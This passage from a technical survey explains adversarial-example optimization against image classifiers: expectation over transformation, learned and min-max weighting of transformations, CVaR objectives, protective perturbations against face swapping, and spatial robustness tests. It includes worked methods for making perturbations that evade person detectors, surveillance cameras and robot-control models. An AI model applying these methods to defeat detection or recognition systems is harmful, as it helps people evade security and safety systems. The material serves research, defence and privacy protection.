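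In 2018, Wu and colleagues averaged the gradients from 20 copies of the image at each step, each with different Gaussian noise, which amounts to EOT with noise as the only transformation. They computed the perturbations on DenseNet-121 and tested them on ResNet-34. These perturbations had lower destruction rates than those from ordinary attacks, not only under noise but also under rotation, blur and JPEG compression.

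Part of this robustness may come from a stronger attack, which can lose more of its effect and still succeed. In a test without any transformation, averaging over noise raised the success rate on ResNet-34 from 59.9% to 87.2% with the same number of gradients.

Under Luo and colleagues' linear account, averaging over noise would not help, because added noise does not change the gradient of a linear score. The benefit must therefore come from the nonlinearity of real networks. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network's gradient contains local fluctuations that other networks do not share, and that averaging removes them.

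In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested whether robustness carries over from one transformation to others. They attacked the segmentation network DeepLab v2 with ε = 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, computing each attack under one random transformation and testing it under the others. The table gives overlap scores in percent, and lower is better for the attacker.

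| Computed with | Tested under JPEG | Blur | Colour jitter | Greyscale | No transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 19.7 | 31.6 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 11.6 |
| Blur | 30.9 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 49.3 | 14.4 |
| Colour jitter | 17.2 | 21.3 | 15.7 | 32.0 | 12.0 |
| Greyscale | 17.4 | 22.4 | 16.3 | 13.6 | 24.4 |
| No transformation | 47.7 | 43.5 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 15.5 |

Simulating the wrong transformation can be worse for the attacker than simulating none. Under greyscale conversion, perturbations computed with blur scored 49.3, compared with 25.2 for those computed without any transformations (lower is better for the attacker). Perturbations computed with greyscale conversion also worked well under the other three transformations.

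A plausible explanation for the one-sidedness is that greyscale conversion mixes the colour channels, so a perturbation that raises red and lowers green partly cancels itself. The optimizer therefore has to change brightness, and brightness changes also survive colour jitter. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels within each channel, so a perturbation optimized under blur can still depend on colour contrasts that greyscale conversion removes. This does not explain why the greyscale perturbations also survived blur.

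Robustness may not even carry over between different strengths of the same transformation. An attack that succeeds at full size can give a different result at half size. In *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2024) optimized one perturbation to produce a different target class at each of three scale factors, near 0.5, 1 and 1.5. ResNet-50 output the intended class for 87.2%, 98.7% and 99.6% of the images, respectively. Because the researchers optimized for this behaviour, it may be rare in ordinary attacks.

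### Thirty transformations tested against each other

The broadest comparison comes from research on protecting photographs from face-swapping programs, which take the identity from a source photograph and put it on the face in another picture. The owner of the source photograph can add a small perturbation before publishing it, so that the program produces a poor likeness. The owner then plays the attacker's role, because the perturbation has to survive any compression, resizing or blurring that happens before someone swaps the face.

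Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, wrote the problem as an EOT objective. If F is the face-swapping program and ℓ measures the difference between two images, the owner solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\ell\big(F(t(x+\delta)),\,F(x)\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The researchers computed each perturbation with a single transformation, then tested it under all 30 transformations. These were types of noise, blur, compression, colour-space change, stylization (such as changes of brightness, contrast or hue) and geometric change. Each test used 1,000 pairs of faces, the face-swapping program SimSwap and ε = 0.05.

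The researchers measured success by identity similarity. A face-recognition network converts the source photograph and the swapped image into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A lower score means better protection. Without perturbation, the average score was about 0.52.

Perturbations computed with normal, uniform or speckle noise protected well against the other two types of noise (scores of 0.25 to 0.32) but gave almost no protection against blur (0.52 to 0.53). Those computed with box blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, protected against more kinds of transformation, scoring 0.24 to 0.38 under blur, noise and colour-space changes. Perturbations computed with changes of hue averaged 0.47 across all tests, and those computed with horizontal flips scored 0.44 to 0.53 on other transformations.

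Blur was also the hardest transformation to survive when it was left out of the optimization. Perturbations computed without it scored 0.52 to 0.55 under box, median and Gaussian blur, while those computed with it scored 0.24 to 0.28. Most perturbations computed with other transformations also failed under JPEG compression.

The linear account predicts the contrast between blur and noise. Suppose a blur averages three neighbouring pixels in a row. A perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε from pixel to pixel keeps only a third of its strength, with its signs reversed, while stripes nine pixels wide keep about 85%. Optimizing under blur therefore favours coarse patterns, which also survive many other changes. Noise does not weaken fine patterns in this way, so a perturbation optimized only for noise may depend on details that blur erases.

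Box blur succeeded in one study, but in tests by Arnab and colleagues, blur carried over poorly and colour changes carried over best. The two groups used different networks, tasks and transformation strengths, so an attacker has to measure which transformations help in their own setting.

The matrix suggests that making the perturbation coarse from the start could avoid the need to simulate every kind of blur or compression. *Phantom* (2026), another method for protecting faces, computes its perturbations at low resolution. The perturbations are meant to lower similarity scores. Under five levels each of JPEG compression, blur and resizing, those scores rose by no more than 10%, and by less than 1% under resizing.

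### How a network can learn the weights

Yao and colleagues then trained a second neural network, the policy network, to choose the weights for each photograph. It is a small image classifier whose outputs are probabilities for pairs of transformation and strength. With 30 transformations at nine strengths each, there are 270 pairs. For each training photograph, the procedure is as follows:

1. The policy network reads the photograph x and outputs the 270 probabilities.
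2. The program draws six pairs and uses them to compute a perturbation in a single gradient step. It repeats this ten times, which gives ten different perturbations.
3. The program applies every transformation in a validation set to each perturbed photograph and runs the face swap. The mean squared difference from the unprotected swap is the reward.
4. It subtracts the average of the ten rewards from each reward.
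5. It changes the policy network to make the choices that led to above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The last step uses REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. Let ω be the weights of the policy network, η the step size, r_j the reward of perturbation j, r̄ the average reward and p_j the product of the probabilities of the six pairs drawn for perturbation j. The update is

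$$\omega\leftarrow\omega+\eta\,\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}(r_j-\bar r)\,\nabla_\omega\log p_j$$

Ordinary backpropagation cannot do this because drawing a pair is a discrete choice, and gradients cannot pass through it. REINFORCE uses the same identity that gives EOT its extra gradient term when the perturbation affects the probability of each transformation, except that here the policy network's weights affect the probabilities. If there were only three perturbations, with rewards of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.07, the average reward would be 0.11. The update would raise the probability of the choices that produced the second perturbation in proportion to 0.05, its distance above the average, and lower the probability of those that produced the first and third in proportion to 0.01 and 0.04.

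The reward has to come from the whole validation set, not just the pairs drawn, because the policy network could otherwise raise it by choosing the easiest transformations. A worst-case method shifts weight towards whichever transformation currently defeats the perturbation, whereas the policy network can give a difficult transformation little weight if training on it does not improve results elsewhere.

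Without a cap, the policy can collapse onto a few pairs, so Yao and colleagues limited the probability of each pair to one sixth, which keeps at least six pairs in use. A lower cap made the weights too similar, and a higher one allowed the collapse.

Training the policy network with five passes through 1,000 photographs takes about 300,000 gradients and at least 1.5 million face swaps for validation on all 30 transformations. Afterwards, the network can choose weights for new photographs without further training. The program then runs PGD for 150 steps and draws new pairs at every step.

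In a run with nine training transformations, the policy network gave high probabilities to Gaussian blur and uniform noise, and near-zero probabilities to hue changes and solarizing, which inverts bright pixel values. These probabilities largely match the transfer test results, although the network learned them only from the rewards.

### Learned weights against uniform weights

The main test compared ordinary PGD, EOT with uniform weights, and EOT with learned weights. It used all 30 transformations for optimization, validation and testing. The table shows identity similarity, so lower values mean better protection.

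| Method | No transformation | All 30 transformations | Blur | Noise | Stylization | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.540 | 0.496 | 0.551 | 0.503 | 0.485 | 0.441 |
| PGD | 0.191 | 0.364 | 0.526 | 0.359 | 0.306 | 0.366 |
| Uniform EOT | 0.308 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.365 | 0.317 | 0.299 |
| Learned weights | 0.180 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.260 | 0.214 | 0.261 |

Uniform EOT gained robustness but protected untransformed photographs less well than PGD, scoring 0.308 compared with 0.191 (lower is better). Learned weights scored 0.180 on untransformed photographs and reduced the average score under transformations by 26% compared with uniform EOT. The results were nearly the same on photographs that the policy network had not seen in training, at 0.238 for learned weights and 0.322 for uniform ones.

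One category, the four kinds of blur, accounts for about 83% of uniform EOT's advantage over PGD in the overall average. Under noise, colour-space changes and stylization, uniform EOT did slightly worse than PGD, which simulated no transformations.

Yao and colleagues conclude that uniform sampling is "fundamentally suboptimal", but their main test doesn't establish this. In that test, uniform EOT optimizes an average over the same 30 transformations used to evaluate it. If the optimizer found the perturbation with the best average, no other weights could produce a better one. The learned weights must therefore have scored higher either because the optimizer didn't find the best perturbation under uniform weights or because the objective differs from the test score.

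The optimizer maximizes a difference between images, while the test measures identity. But the learned weights also produced larger pixel differences on the validation transformations, so poor optimization is probably an important part of the explanation. Drawing uniformly from 270 pairs makes the sampled gradients vary widely, and each PGD step was a fifth of the budget, which makes it harder for random errors to cancel. Concentrating the draws on useful pairs probably gives the optimizer a more consistent direction.

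Uniform EOT stopped improving after about 50 steps, while EOT with learned weights kept improving until about 150. Yao and colleagues varied the number of steps but did not report tests with a smaller step size or more samples per step, so it is unclear how much of the gap a better-tuned uniform attack could close.

Learned weights improved on uniform EOT least for geometric changes, by only 13%. The vertical flip distorts the scores in this category, because an upside-down face defeats the swap even with little protection and scores about 0.07. If both methods score about the same on the flip, leaving it out barely changes the 13%. Geometric changes such as cropping and horizontal flipping were also hard to cover by training on other transformations, which may have left the policy network less to exploit.

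### Transformations missing from the optimization

An attacker may not know which transformations the perturbation will undergo, so *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) treats known and unknown transformations as separate threat models. Yao and colleagues tested the unknown case in two ways, both using separate sets of transformations for optimization, validation and testing.

When each category of transformation was divided among the three sets, learned weights scored 0.281 on the unseen transformations, compared with 0.380 for uniform EOT and 0.393 for PGD. For example, the optimization used box and motion blur, while the test used Gaussian blur.

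In the harder test, each stage used different categories of transformation. The optimizer used blur and stylization, the policy network's rewards came from noise and geometric changes, and the final test used colour-space changes and compression. Learned weights scored 0.280, 16% better than the next best method, plain PGD, at 0.335. Uniform EOT scored 0.364, so optimizing over the wrong transformations was again worse than using none.

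Both tests included blur in the optimization set, which probably helped. In the transfer tests, perturbations computed without blur gave almost no protection against it, so a split with blur only in the test set would probably be much harder. The policy network learns to do well on whatever the validation set contains, so if that set leaves out JPEG compression, the network gets no reward for preparing for it.

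### Sequences of changes and other models

Yao and colleagues applied one transformation at a time in their tests, but a photograph shared online may go through several. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested the effect of compressing an image with JPEG and then shrinking it to half its width and height. One of the methods they tested, DF-RAP, simulates the compression used by social networks.

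They compared edited versions of protected and unprotected photographs by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Without further processing, DF-RAP disrupted the editing program and kept the similarity at 0.51. Compression and shrinking together raised it to 0.88 and removed most of the protection, although DF-RAP had been fairly robust to compression alone. FaceLock, which they tested against a different editing program, lost less protection, with similarity rising from 0.52 to 0.60.

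Testing every sequence soon becomes impractical, since 30 transformations form 870 ordered pairs. An optimizer can sample sequences instead. *DP^2-VL* (2026), a method that protects photo collections, applies one or more changes at each step from a fixed list: blur, noise, resizing, cropping and covering part of the image.

The identity score needs care too, because face swapping loses some of the source person's identity even when it works. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, correct for this by comparing the identity loss D with and without protection:

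$$1-\frac{D(x,F(x))}{D(x,F(x+\delta))}$$

The result is 0 if the perturbation has no effect and rises towards 1 as it destroys more of the identity. If D is one minus the similarity, Yao and colleagues' averages under transformations give roughly 0.21 for PGD, 0.25 for uniform EOT and 0.34 for learned weights. The ranking stays the same, so this bias does not explain the advantage of learned weights.

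Baek and colleagues also found that the strongest results against a known generator often reflected overfitting to it. This is a concern for the learned weights, because Yao and colleagues assumed full access to the face-swapping program, and someone who publishes a photograph cannot know which program a forger will use. The benchmark covers PGD, DF-RAP and five other methods but not learned weights, and no one seems to have independently replicated Yao and colleagues' results by October 2026.

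### Weights in physical attacks

The evidence for learned weights comes entirely from digital experiments on one kind of task. For physical attacks, Sava, Schulze and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing the Impact of Transformations on Physical Adversarial Attacks* that some transformations were essential regardless of the target class. Others helped only in some situations, for example at long range but not close up. These results support choosing transformations for a particular use, but they do not show that a policy network would choose better than a person.

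Recent physical attacks still use lists of transformations and ranges that their designers set by hand. *AdvScene* averages over eight transformed views per step and scales colour, brightness and contrast by factors from 0.75 to 1.25. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) attacks models that control robots. It also uses eight draws per step, and it places the patch uniformly at random.

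PadvFace, which Yao and colleagues cite, may be the closest example of an adaptive distribution in a physical attack. It makes adversarial stickers for faces using a curriculum, which introduces variations in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. A curriculum changes which variations the optimizer uses over time, but it does not learn their weights from validation results.

Other work learns the transformation itself. *TRAP* uses a small neural network to predict how printing and photographing a patch changes its colours. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes a similar approach that uses digital images paired with photographs of their printed versions. Both make the simulated views more realistic, but the attacker still has to decide how often to sample each kind of view.

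The attacker could also learn the weights from real photographs, because REINFORCE requires only the reward's value, not its gradient. The attacker could print each perturbation, photograph it and use its success rate as the reward. With ten perturbations per update, this would soon require thousands of prints. Hingun and colleagues' measurements of real street signs could provide a validation set with less work.

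## Average success versus success in the worst view

EOT maximizes an average over views, however the attacker weights them, so a perturbation can score well even if it always fails in some views. An attacker who cannot tolerate a single failure needs a different objective, one that scores each perturbation only by its result under the least favourable transformation.

### Two goals for an attacker

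The average-case objective is EOT's mean log probability. The worst-case objective replaces the mean with a minimum:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{t\in T}\ \log P(y_{\text{adv}}\mid t(x+\delta))$$

Here it does not matter how often each transformation occurs, only whether it can occur.

Average success suits an attacker who needs to fool most frames of a video. A perturbation that works in 80% of frames would normally be enough to defeat the majority vote over frames that Lu and colleagues proposed for cars. Worst-case success suits someone who wants a surveillance camera never to recognize them, because one correct frame may raise the alarm. To have a 90% chance of going unrecognized in 100 independent frames, this person needs a success rate of about 99.9% per frame.

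Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues report adversariality, which is an average. If success required the classifier to label every photograph "rifle", their printed turtle would count as a failure.

### Two views that share one budget

A small example shows how the objectives differ. Suppose a camera sees view A 90% of the time and view B 10% of the time. The perturbation has one coordinate for each view, and the attacker's score in a view equals that coordinate. The budget limits the perturbation's length to 1, so the squares of the two coordinates sum to at most 1. The attack succeeds in a view if the score there exceeds a threshold.

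Maximizing the mean score, 0.9δ_A + 0.1δ_B, gives the perturbation (0.99, 0.11). Maximizing the lower of the two scores gives (0.71, 0.71). At a threshold of 0.5, the first perturbation succeeds only in view A, while the second succeeds in both. At a threshold of 0.8, the first still succeeds in view A, but the second fails in both.

The worst-case objective can therefore produce the higher average success rate, as it does at 0.5. It can also ruin an attack by using budget on a view where success is impossible. If T includes distances at which a sign covers only a few pixels, every perturbation fails there, and the minimum gives no information about how to improve the other views. The attacker has to remove such views from T first.

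Success in the worst view is also harder to estimate than average success. If an attack fails in 1% of views, a random sample of 40 views has a 67% chance of missing every failure. Searching for the worst view directly is difficult too, because following gradients is an unreliable way to find the worst rotation.

### Why the logarithm already favours difficult views

The example maximized the mean score, but the logarithm in EOT gives extra weight to views where the attack does badly. A target-class probability of 0.01 contributes a loss of 4.6, while a probability of 0.9 contributes only 0.1.

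When the views in a list are equally likely, EOT in effect maximizes the product of the target class's probabilities across them, because adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If the network drew its answer at random in each view, according to its own probabilities, this product would be the chance of getting the target class in every view. EOT is therefore already a compromise between average and worst-case success.

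To see the effect in the example, let the target's probability in a view with score s be

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-s_0)}}$$

where s₀ is the threshold, so the probability passes 50% there. The table shows the share of views in which each perturbation succeeds.

| Objective | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Lowest score | 100% | 100% | 0% |
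| Mean log probability | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Maximizing the mean log probability gives the perturbations (0.81, 0.59), (0.86, 0.51) and (0.91, 0.41) at the three thresholds. These achieve the best possible success rate at 0.5 and 0.8, but not at 0.7, where an even split would have succeeded in both views. EOT can therefore miss the best success rate even with a perfect optimizer.

Leaving out the logarithm changes which views count most. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020), which studies transparent patches, writes the EOT objective as the mean of the target-class probability P. With two classes, this changes the weight on each view's score gradient from 1 − P to P(1 − P), so a view at P = 0.01 gets about a ninth of the weight of a view at P = 0.9, instead of about ten times as much.

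An untargeted attack that minimizes the true class's log probability does the opposite, giving most weight to views where it already works. Maximizing the logarithm of one minus the true class's probability would restore the emphasis on difficult views.

### Weights that follow the most difficult transformations

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, adjust the weights during the attack. They divide the transformations into K types, such as crops and flips. Let F_i be the attacker's mean loss over transformations of type i, which is low when the attack succeeds, and let w_i be the weight of that type. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1. The attacker solves

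$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iF_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

The maximization over w moves weight towards the types with the highest loss. The last term penalizes unequal weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, all the weight would go to the worst type, which could change at every step. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes the optimization unstable.

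For fixed losses, the best weights have a simple form, as long as none of them comes out negative:

$$w_i=\frac1K+\frac{F_i-\bar F}{\gamma}$$

Here F̄ is the mean of the K losses. With two types, losses of 4 and 1, and γ = 10, the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. A very large γ makes all the weights equal, which gives ordinary EOT, and a γ close to zero gives the worst case over types. Within each type, the objective is still an average, so a rare bad crop can go unnoticed.

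The attack alternates between two updates:

1. Keep the weights fixed and take one PGD step on δ to lower the weighted loss.
2. Keep δ fixed and add β(F_i − γ(w_i − 1/K)) to each weight, where β is a step size. Then subtract the same number from every weight and set negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the weights again add up to 1.

In the example, with β = 0.01, the first update moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.515 and 0.485. Each further update covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.65 and 0.35. The second step needs only the K loss values and no network gradient, so it adds little computation.

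Wang and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, at a rate proportional to one over the number of steps. The proof assumes that the gradients of the losses change smoothly, which is not true of ordinary networks with kinks. A stationary point also may not be the best perturbation.

### Six versions of the same image

An earlier version of the paper, *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (2019), reports the detailed comparison with EOT. Wang and colleagues attacked four small networks on CIFAR-10, using 20-step untargeted attacks with ε = 0.03 (about 8/255). Each perturbation had to work on six versions of an image: the original, a left–right mirror image, an upside-down copy, a brightened copy, a copy with altered mid-tones (gamma correction) and an enlarged central crop.

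The group success rate is the share of images for which the attack succeeds on all six versions.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Group success, equal weights | Group success, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully connected | 55.36% | 55.88% | 60.03% |
| B, All-CNN | 84.18% | 72.21% | 77.43% |
| C, LeNet | 64.95% | 56.51% | 63.58% |
| D, larger LeNet | 74.89% | 61.13% | 67.49% |

The average improvement was 9.39% in relative terms, or 5.7 percentage points. On network A, the attack with equal weights succeeded on 85.05% of all the versions, yet the network still recognized 44% of the images in at least one version.

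The worst-case method made the attacks on untransformed images slightly weaker. Network A classified 10.80% of the attacked originals correctly with equal weights and 12.14% with min-max weights. The attacks on mirrored images became stronger, lowering the network's accuracy from 21.93% to 18.05%. Average attack success over the six versions rose slightly on all four networks.

Part of the gain probably comes from the choice of versions. The original, the brightened copy and the gamma-corrected copy keep every pixel in the same place, so a perturbation that works on one tends to work on the others. With equal weights, these three similar versions get half of the total weight. On all four networks, the min-max attack became weaker on these three and stronger on mirrored and cropped images. An attacker could have corrected some of this imbalance by hand.

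The success rates also include images that the networks misclassify without any attack. Network A misclassifies about 45% of the original images, so its group success rate overstates the effect of the perturbations. This affects both methods and does not explain the difference between them.

Random transformations reduced the advantage. In a test that applied flips and brightening with a probability of 80% and varied the crop size, the relative improvement was only 4.31%. Adding a fixed rotation of 30 degrees to the original list gave an improvement of 8.22%. The random test is closer to how an attacker would use EOT for a physical object, though none of these tests involved a camera or a large network.

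The loss function also matters. Wang and colleagues used a margin loss, which rewards the attacker for raising a wrong class's score above the true class's until the lead reaches 50 points. Below that limit, this loss gives no extra weight to difficult views, whereas the targeted log probability does. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much min-max weights would add to a targeted EOT attack.

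### When the worst case costs average success

The same method gave larger gains and larger losses when the inputs had less in common. Wang and colleagues computed one perturbation for each group of ten different CIFAR-10 images and tested it on GoogLeNet. Compared with equal weights, min-max weights raised the share of groups with success on all ten images from 0.4% to 2.4%, which the paper lists as a relative improvement of 600%. Average success fell from 59.01% to 45.46%, so an attacker who wanted to fool as many images as possible would have done better with equal weights.

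They also attacked four networks at once, which tests why changing the weights helps. The table shows how often a perturbation fooled all four. The fixed-weight attack used the min-max attack's average final weights from the start.

| Images | Equal weights | Fixed unequal weights | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.17% | 77.84% | 90.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.29% | 81.04% | 84.36% |

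In both cases, about 70% of the gain came from better weights on average, and the rest came from adapting them to each image and each stage of the attack. On MNIST, the weight of one difficult network rose to 0.45, then fell to 0.3 once the attack had made progress against that network.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, used min-max optimization to design a shirt to hide its wearer from two detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), this gave a much higher success rate against the more difficult detector than averaging did. But the worst case was over detectors, not over poses or camera positions. The survey gives the shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 as 74% in digital tests and 57% in physical ones.

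### Averaging only the worst views

An attacker can choose an objective between the mean and the minimum. One option is to average the loss over only the worst share τ of views, such as the worst 10%. Finance researchers call this quantity conditional value at risk (CVaR). Let L be the loss in a random view, −log P(y_adv | t(x′)). Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{c}\Big\{c+\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,L-c)\big]\Big\}$$

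The best value of c is a cut-off that only the worst share τ of the losses exceeds. At τ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches zero it approaches the worst case. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) describes an equivalent form, in which an adversary reweights the views to maximize the mean loss but can multiply the weight of any view by at most 1/τ. This cap plays the same role as γ in the min-max method.

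*World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a paper on motion planning, gives the weights for two outcomes. If the worse outcome has probability p below τ, its weight is p/τ. In the example with views A and B, averaging over the worst quarter of views (τ = 0.25) raises the weight of B from 0.1 to 0.4. Applying these weights to the scores gives the perturbation (0.83, 0.55), which succeeds in both views at a threshold of 0.5 and still succeeds in view A at 0.8. At τ = 0.2, the solution is already the even split, (0.71, 0.71).

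A quantile objective instead minimizes a loss threshold that at most a share ρ of views may exceed. It suits an attacker who needs success in, say, 95% of views and does not care how badly the attack fails in the rest. In the example, allowing failure in 10% of views lets the attacker ignore B and use the whole budget on A. Allowing failure in only 9% gives the worst-case objective again, because B makes up more than 9% of views.

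Quantiles are awkward to optimize because in a sample of views, only the one at the cut-off supplies a gradient. CVaR, the mean loss over a chosen fraction of the worst views, is easier to optimize and is never lower than the corresponding quantile. So if the mean loss over the worst 5% of views is below 0.69, the target class has a probability above 50% in at least 95% of views.

Using only the worst views makes the gradient noisier. With 40 views per step and τ = 0.1, only the four worst views contribute. If gradients vary about as much among these as among all views, the typical error is about 3.2 times as large as for the full average, and matching the full average's error would take ten times as many views.

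There is also a smooth family of objectives, in which a number k controls the emphasis on high losses:

$$\frac1k\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{kL}\big]$$

Since L is the negative logarithm of P, changing k changes the kind of average that the attacker applies to the probabilities. The last column gives that average for two equally likely views, one where P is 0.9 and one where it is 0.01.

| k | Average of the probabilities | Value |
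|---|---|---|
| −1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.455 |
| Approaching 0 | Geometric mean, equivalent to EOT | 0.095 |
| 1 | Harmonic mean | 0.020 |
| Approaching infinity | Lowest probability | 0.010 |

An attacker can therefore move from EOT towards the worst case by raising k. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) report in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that when training networks with such an objective, gradients become unstable if k is high. They also point out that k, unlike τ or ρ, has no clear meaning as a share of views.

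### Networks that withstand most perturbations

Robey and colleagues developed a method for defenders. They call a network probabilistically robust on an image if a random perturbation causes an error with probability at most ρ. To train for this, they draw random perturbations of each image, estimate the CVaR cut-off and update the network using only the perturbations whose loss exceeds it. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of robustness, restates the same training objective.

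On CIFAR-10, the perturbations changed each pixel value by a random amount up to 8/255. The table shows accuracy on clean images, the share of images the network classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations, and accuracy under a PGD attack.

| Training | Clean images | At least 99% of random perturbations | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On PGD examples | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
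| With CVaR | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

CVaR training gave the best result for random perturbations and barely reduced accuracy on clean images, but it gave the network no protection against an attacker who searched for the worst perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and so few of the possible combinations of changes to them are harmful that random sampling almost never finds one.

Changes of view involve far fewer numbers than random pixel changes, perhaps an angle or two, a distance and a light level. Suppose an attack fails only when each of three such numbers falls within a particular tenth of its range. Those failures make up 0.1% of all views, so a test with 1,000 random views would find one on average. Success in 99% of sampled views is therefore probably better evidence about the worst view than the results for random pixel changes suggest. Those results don't measure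 robustness to rotation or lighting.

### What later attacks optimize

As of October 2026, no published attack seems to optimize CVaR or a quantile over changes of view. The nearest approach is in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which renders a 3D face model with a patch on it under varying viewpoints and lighting, and samples high-loss views more often. If the sampling weights each view by e^{kL}, the sampled gradients average to the gradient of the smooth objective above.

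Yang and colleagues report better results than earlier attacks in simulation and in physical tests. But their method also replaced flat image transformations with a 3D face, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the sampling. For training, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) goes further by learning a distribution of harmful viewpoints, with an entropy term that keeps it broad.

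Other attackers weight views by their importance to the task instead of their difficulty. *Tex3D* (2026) disrupts the model that controls a robot by altering the textures of objects the robot handles. The attack averages over several viewpoints and over the hundreds of time steps in a task, with extra weight on critical frames. This weighting makes sense when one wrong movement at a critical moment can spoil the whole task, but the attack can still fail from a single bad viewpoint.

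Plain averaging remains common, for example in *The Outline of Deception* and in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, from October 2026. An equal average is reasonable for attacks that only need to work most of the time. The success rates such papers report are the wrong measure for an attacker who must never be recognized, because they do not show whether the failures are scattered across views or fall in one view that every camera will eventually reach.

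## Training networks to withstand transformations

Like an attacker, a defender must choose between the average case and the worst case. Training can lower a network's mean loss over random transformations or its loss under the most damaging ones. The defender must first decide which of two threats to train against.

### Unlucky views and optimized perturbations

An ordinary picture can cause an error merely because the camera sees it at an unlucky angle. An EOT perturbation is designed to cause errors at almost every angle. With L as the loss and y as the true class, the two attackers solve

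$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Unlucky view:}\quad&\max_{t\in T}\ L(t(x),\,y)\\
\text{EOT:}\quad&\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(t(x+\delta),\,y)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

An attacker searching for a view that the network misclassifies chooses perhaps three numbers, an angle and two shifts, without altering the picture itself. An EOT attacker instead chooses hundreds of thousands of pixel values, while the angle varies at random.

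A network that withstands transformations can still be vulnerable to EOT. Suppose its output for any image stays the same however the image is rotated. Rotation alone cannot fool this network, but a perturbation that fools it at one angle works at every angle, so the attacker doesn't need EOT to make the perturbation survive rotation. Real networks are only approximately invariant, but Gao and colleagues found that retraining on transformed images weakened randomized defences, which supports the same conclusion.

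Making a network robust to small pixel changes does not protect it against views that happen to fool it either. Shifting a picture by one pixel can change a pixel value from 0 to 1 where black meets white. That change is about 32 times a limit of 8/255, so the shifted picture is far outside the range that pixel-based training covers.

### Errors from rotation and shifting alone

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017; final version 2019), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues measured how often classifiers mislabel otherwise unperturbed images after small rotations and shifts. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

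Their strongest attack was a grid search. It tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and succeeded if the network got any of them wrong. They compared it with ten random tries and with 200 steps of gradient search on the angle and shifts. The table shows the accuracy of networks with standard training.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
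| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search caused about as many errors as a single random transformation. Across the three datasets, it caused only 27 to 33% as many errors as grid search. Plots of the loss against angle and shift showed many low peaks where the search gets stuck and, on MNIST, large flat regions with no slope to follow. Mądry and colleagues had found no such problem when they restarted the search for pixel perturbations.

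EOT avoids this problem by drawing the transformations at random, but a defender who wants to train on the worst angle can't avoid it so easily.

The errors are concentrated in certain images. If every CIFAR-10 image were equally likely to fail under each random transformation, accuracy under the worst of ten transformations would be below 1%, but it was 20.1%. Combining shifts and rotations also lowered accuracy more than either did alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the grid was 66.2% with only shifts, 24.7% with only rotations, and 2.8% with both.

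Rotating and shifting an image pushes parts of it out of the frame, which might have explained the errors. To check, the researchers placed the images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost. Accuracy under the grid attack was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it was 15.4%, lower than without the canvas.

### Random augmentation and worst-of-k training

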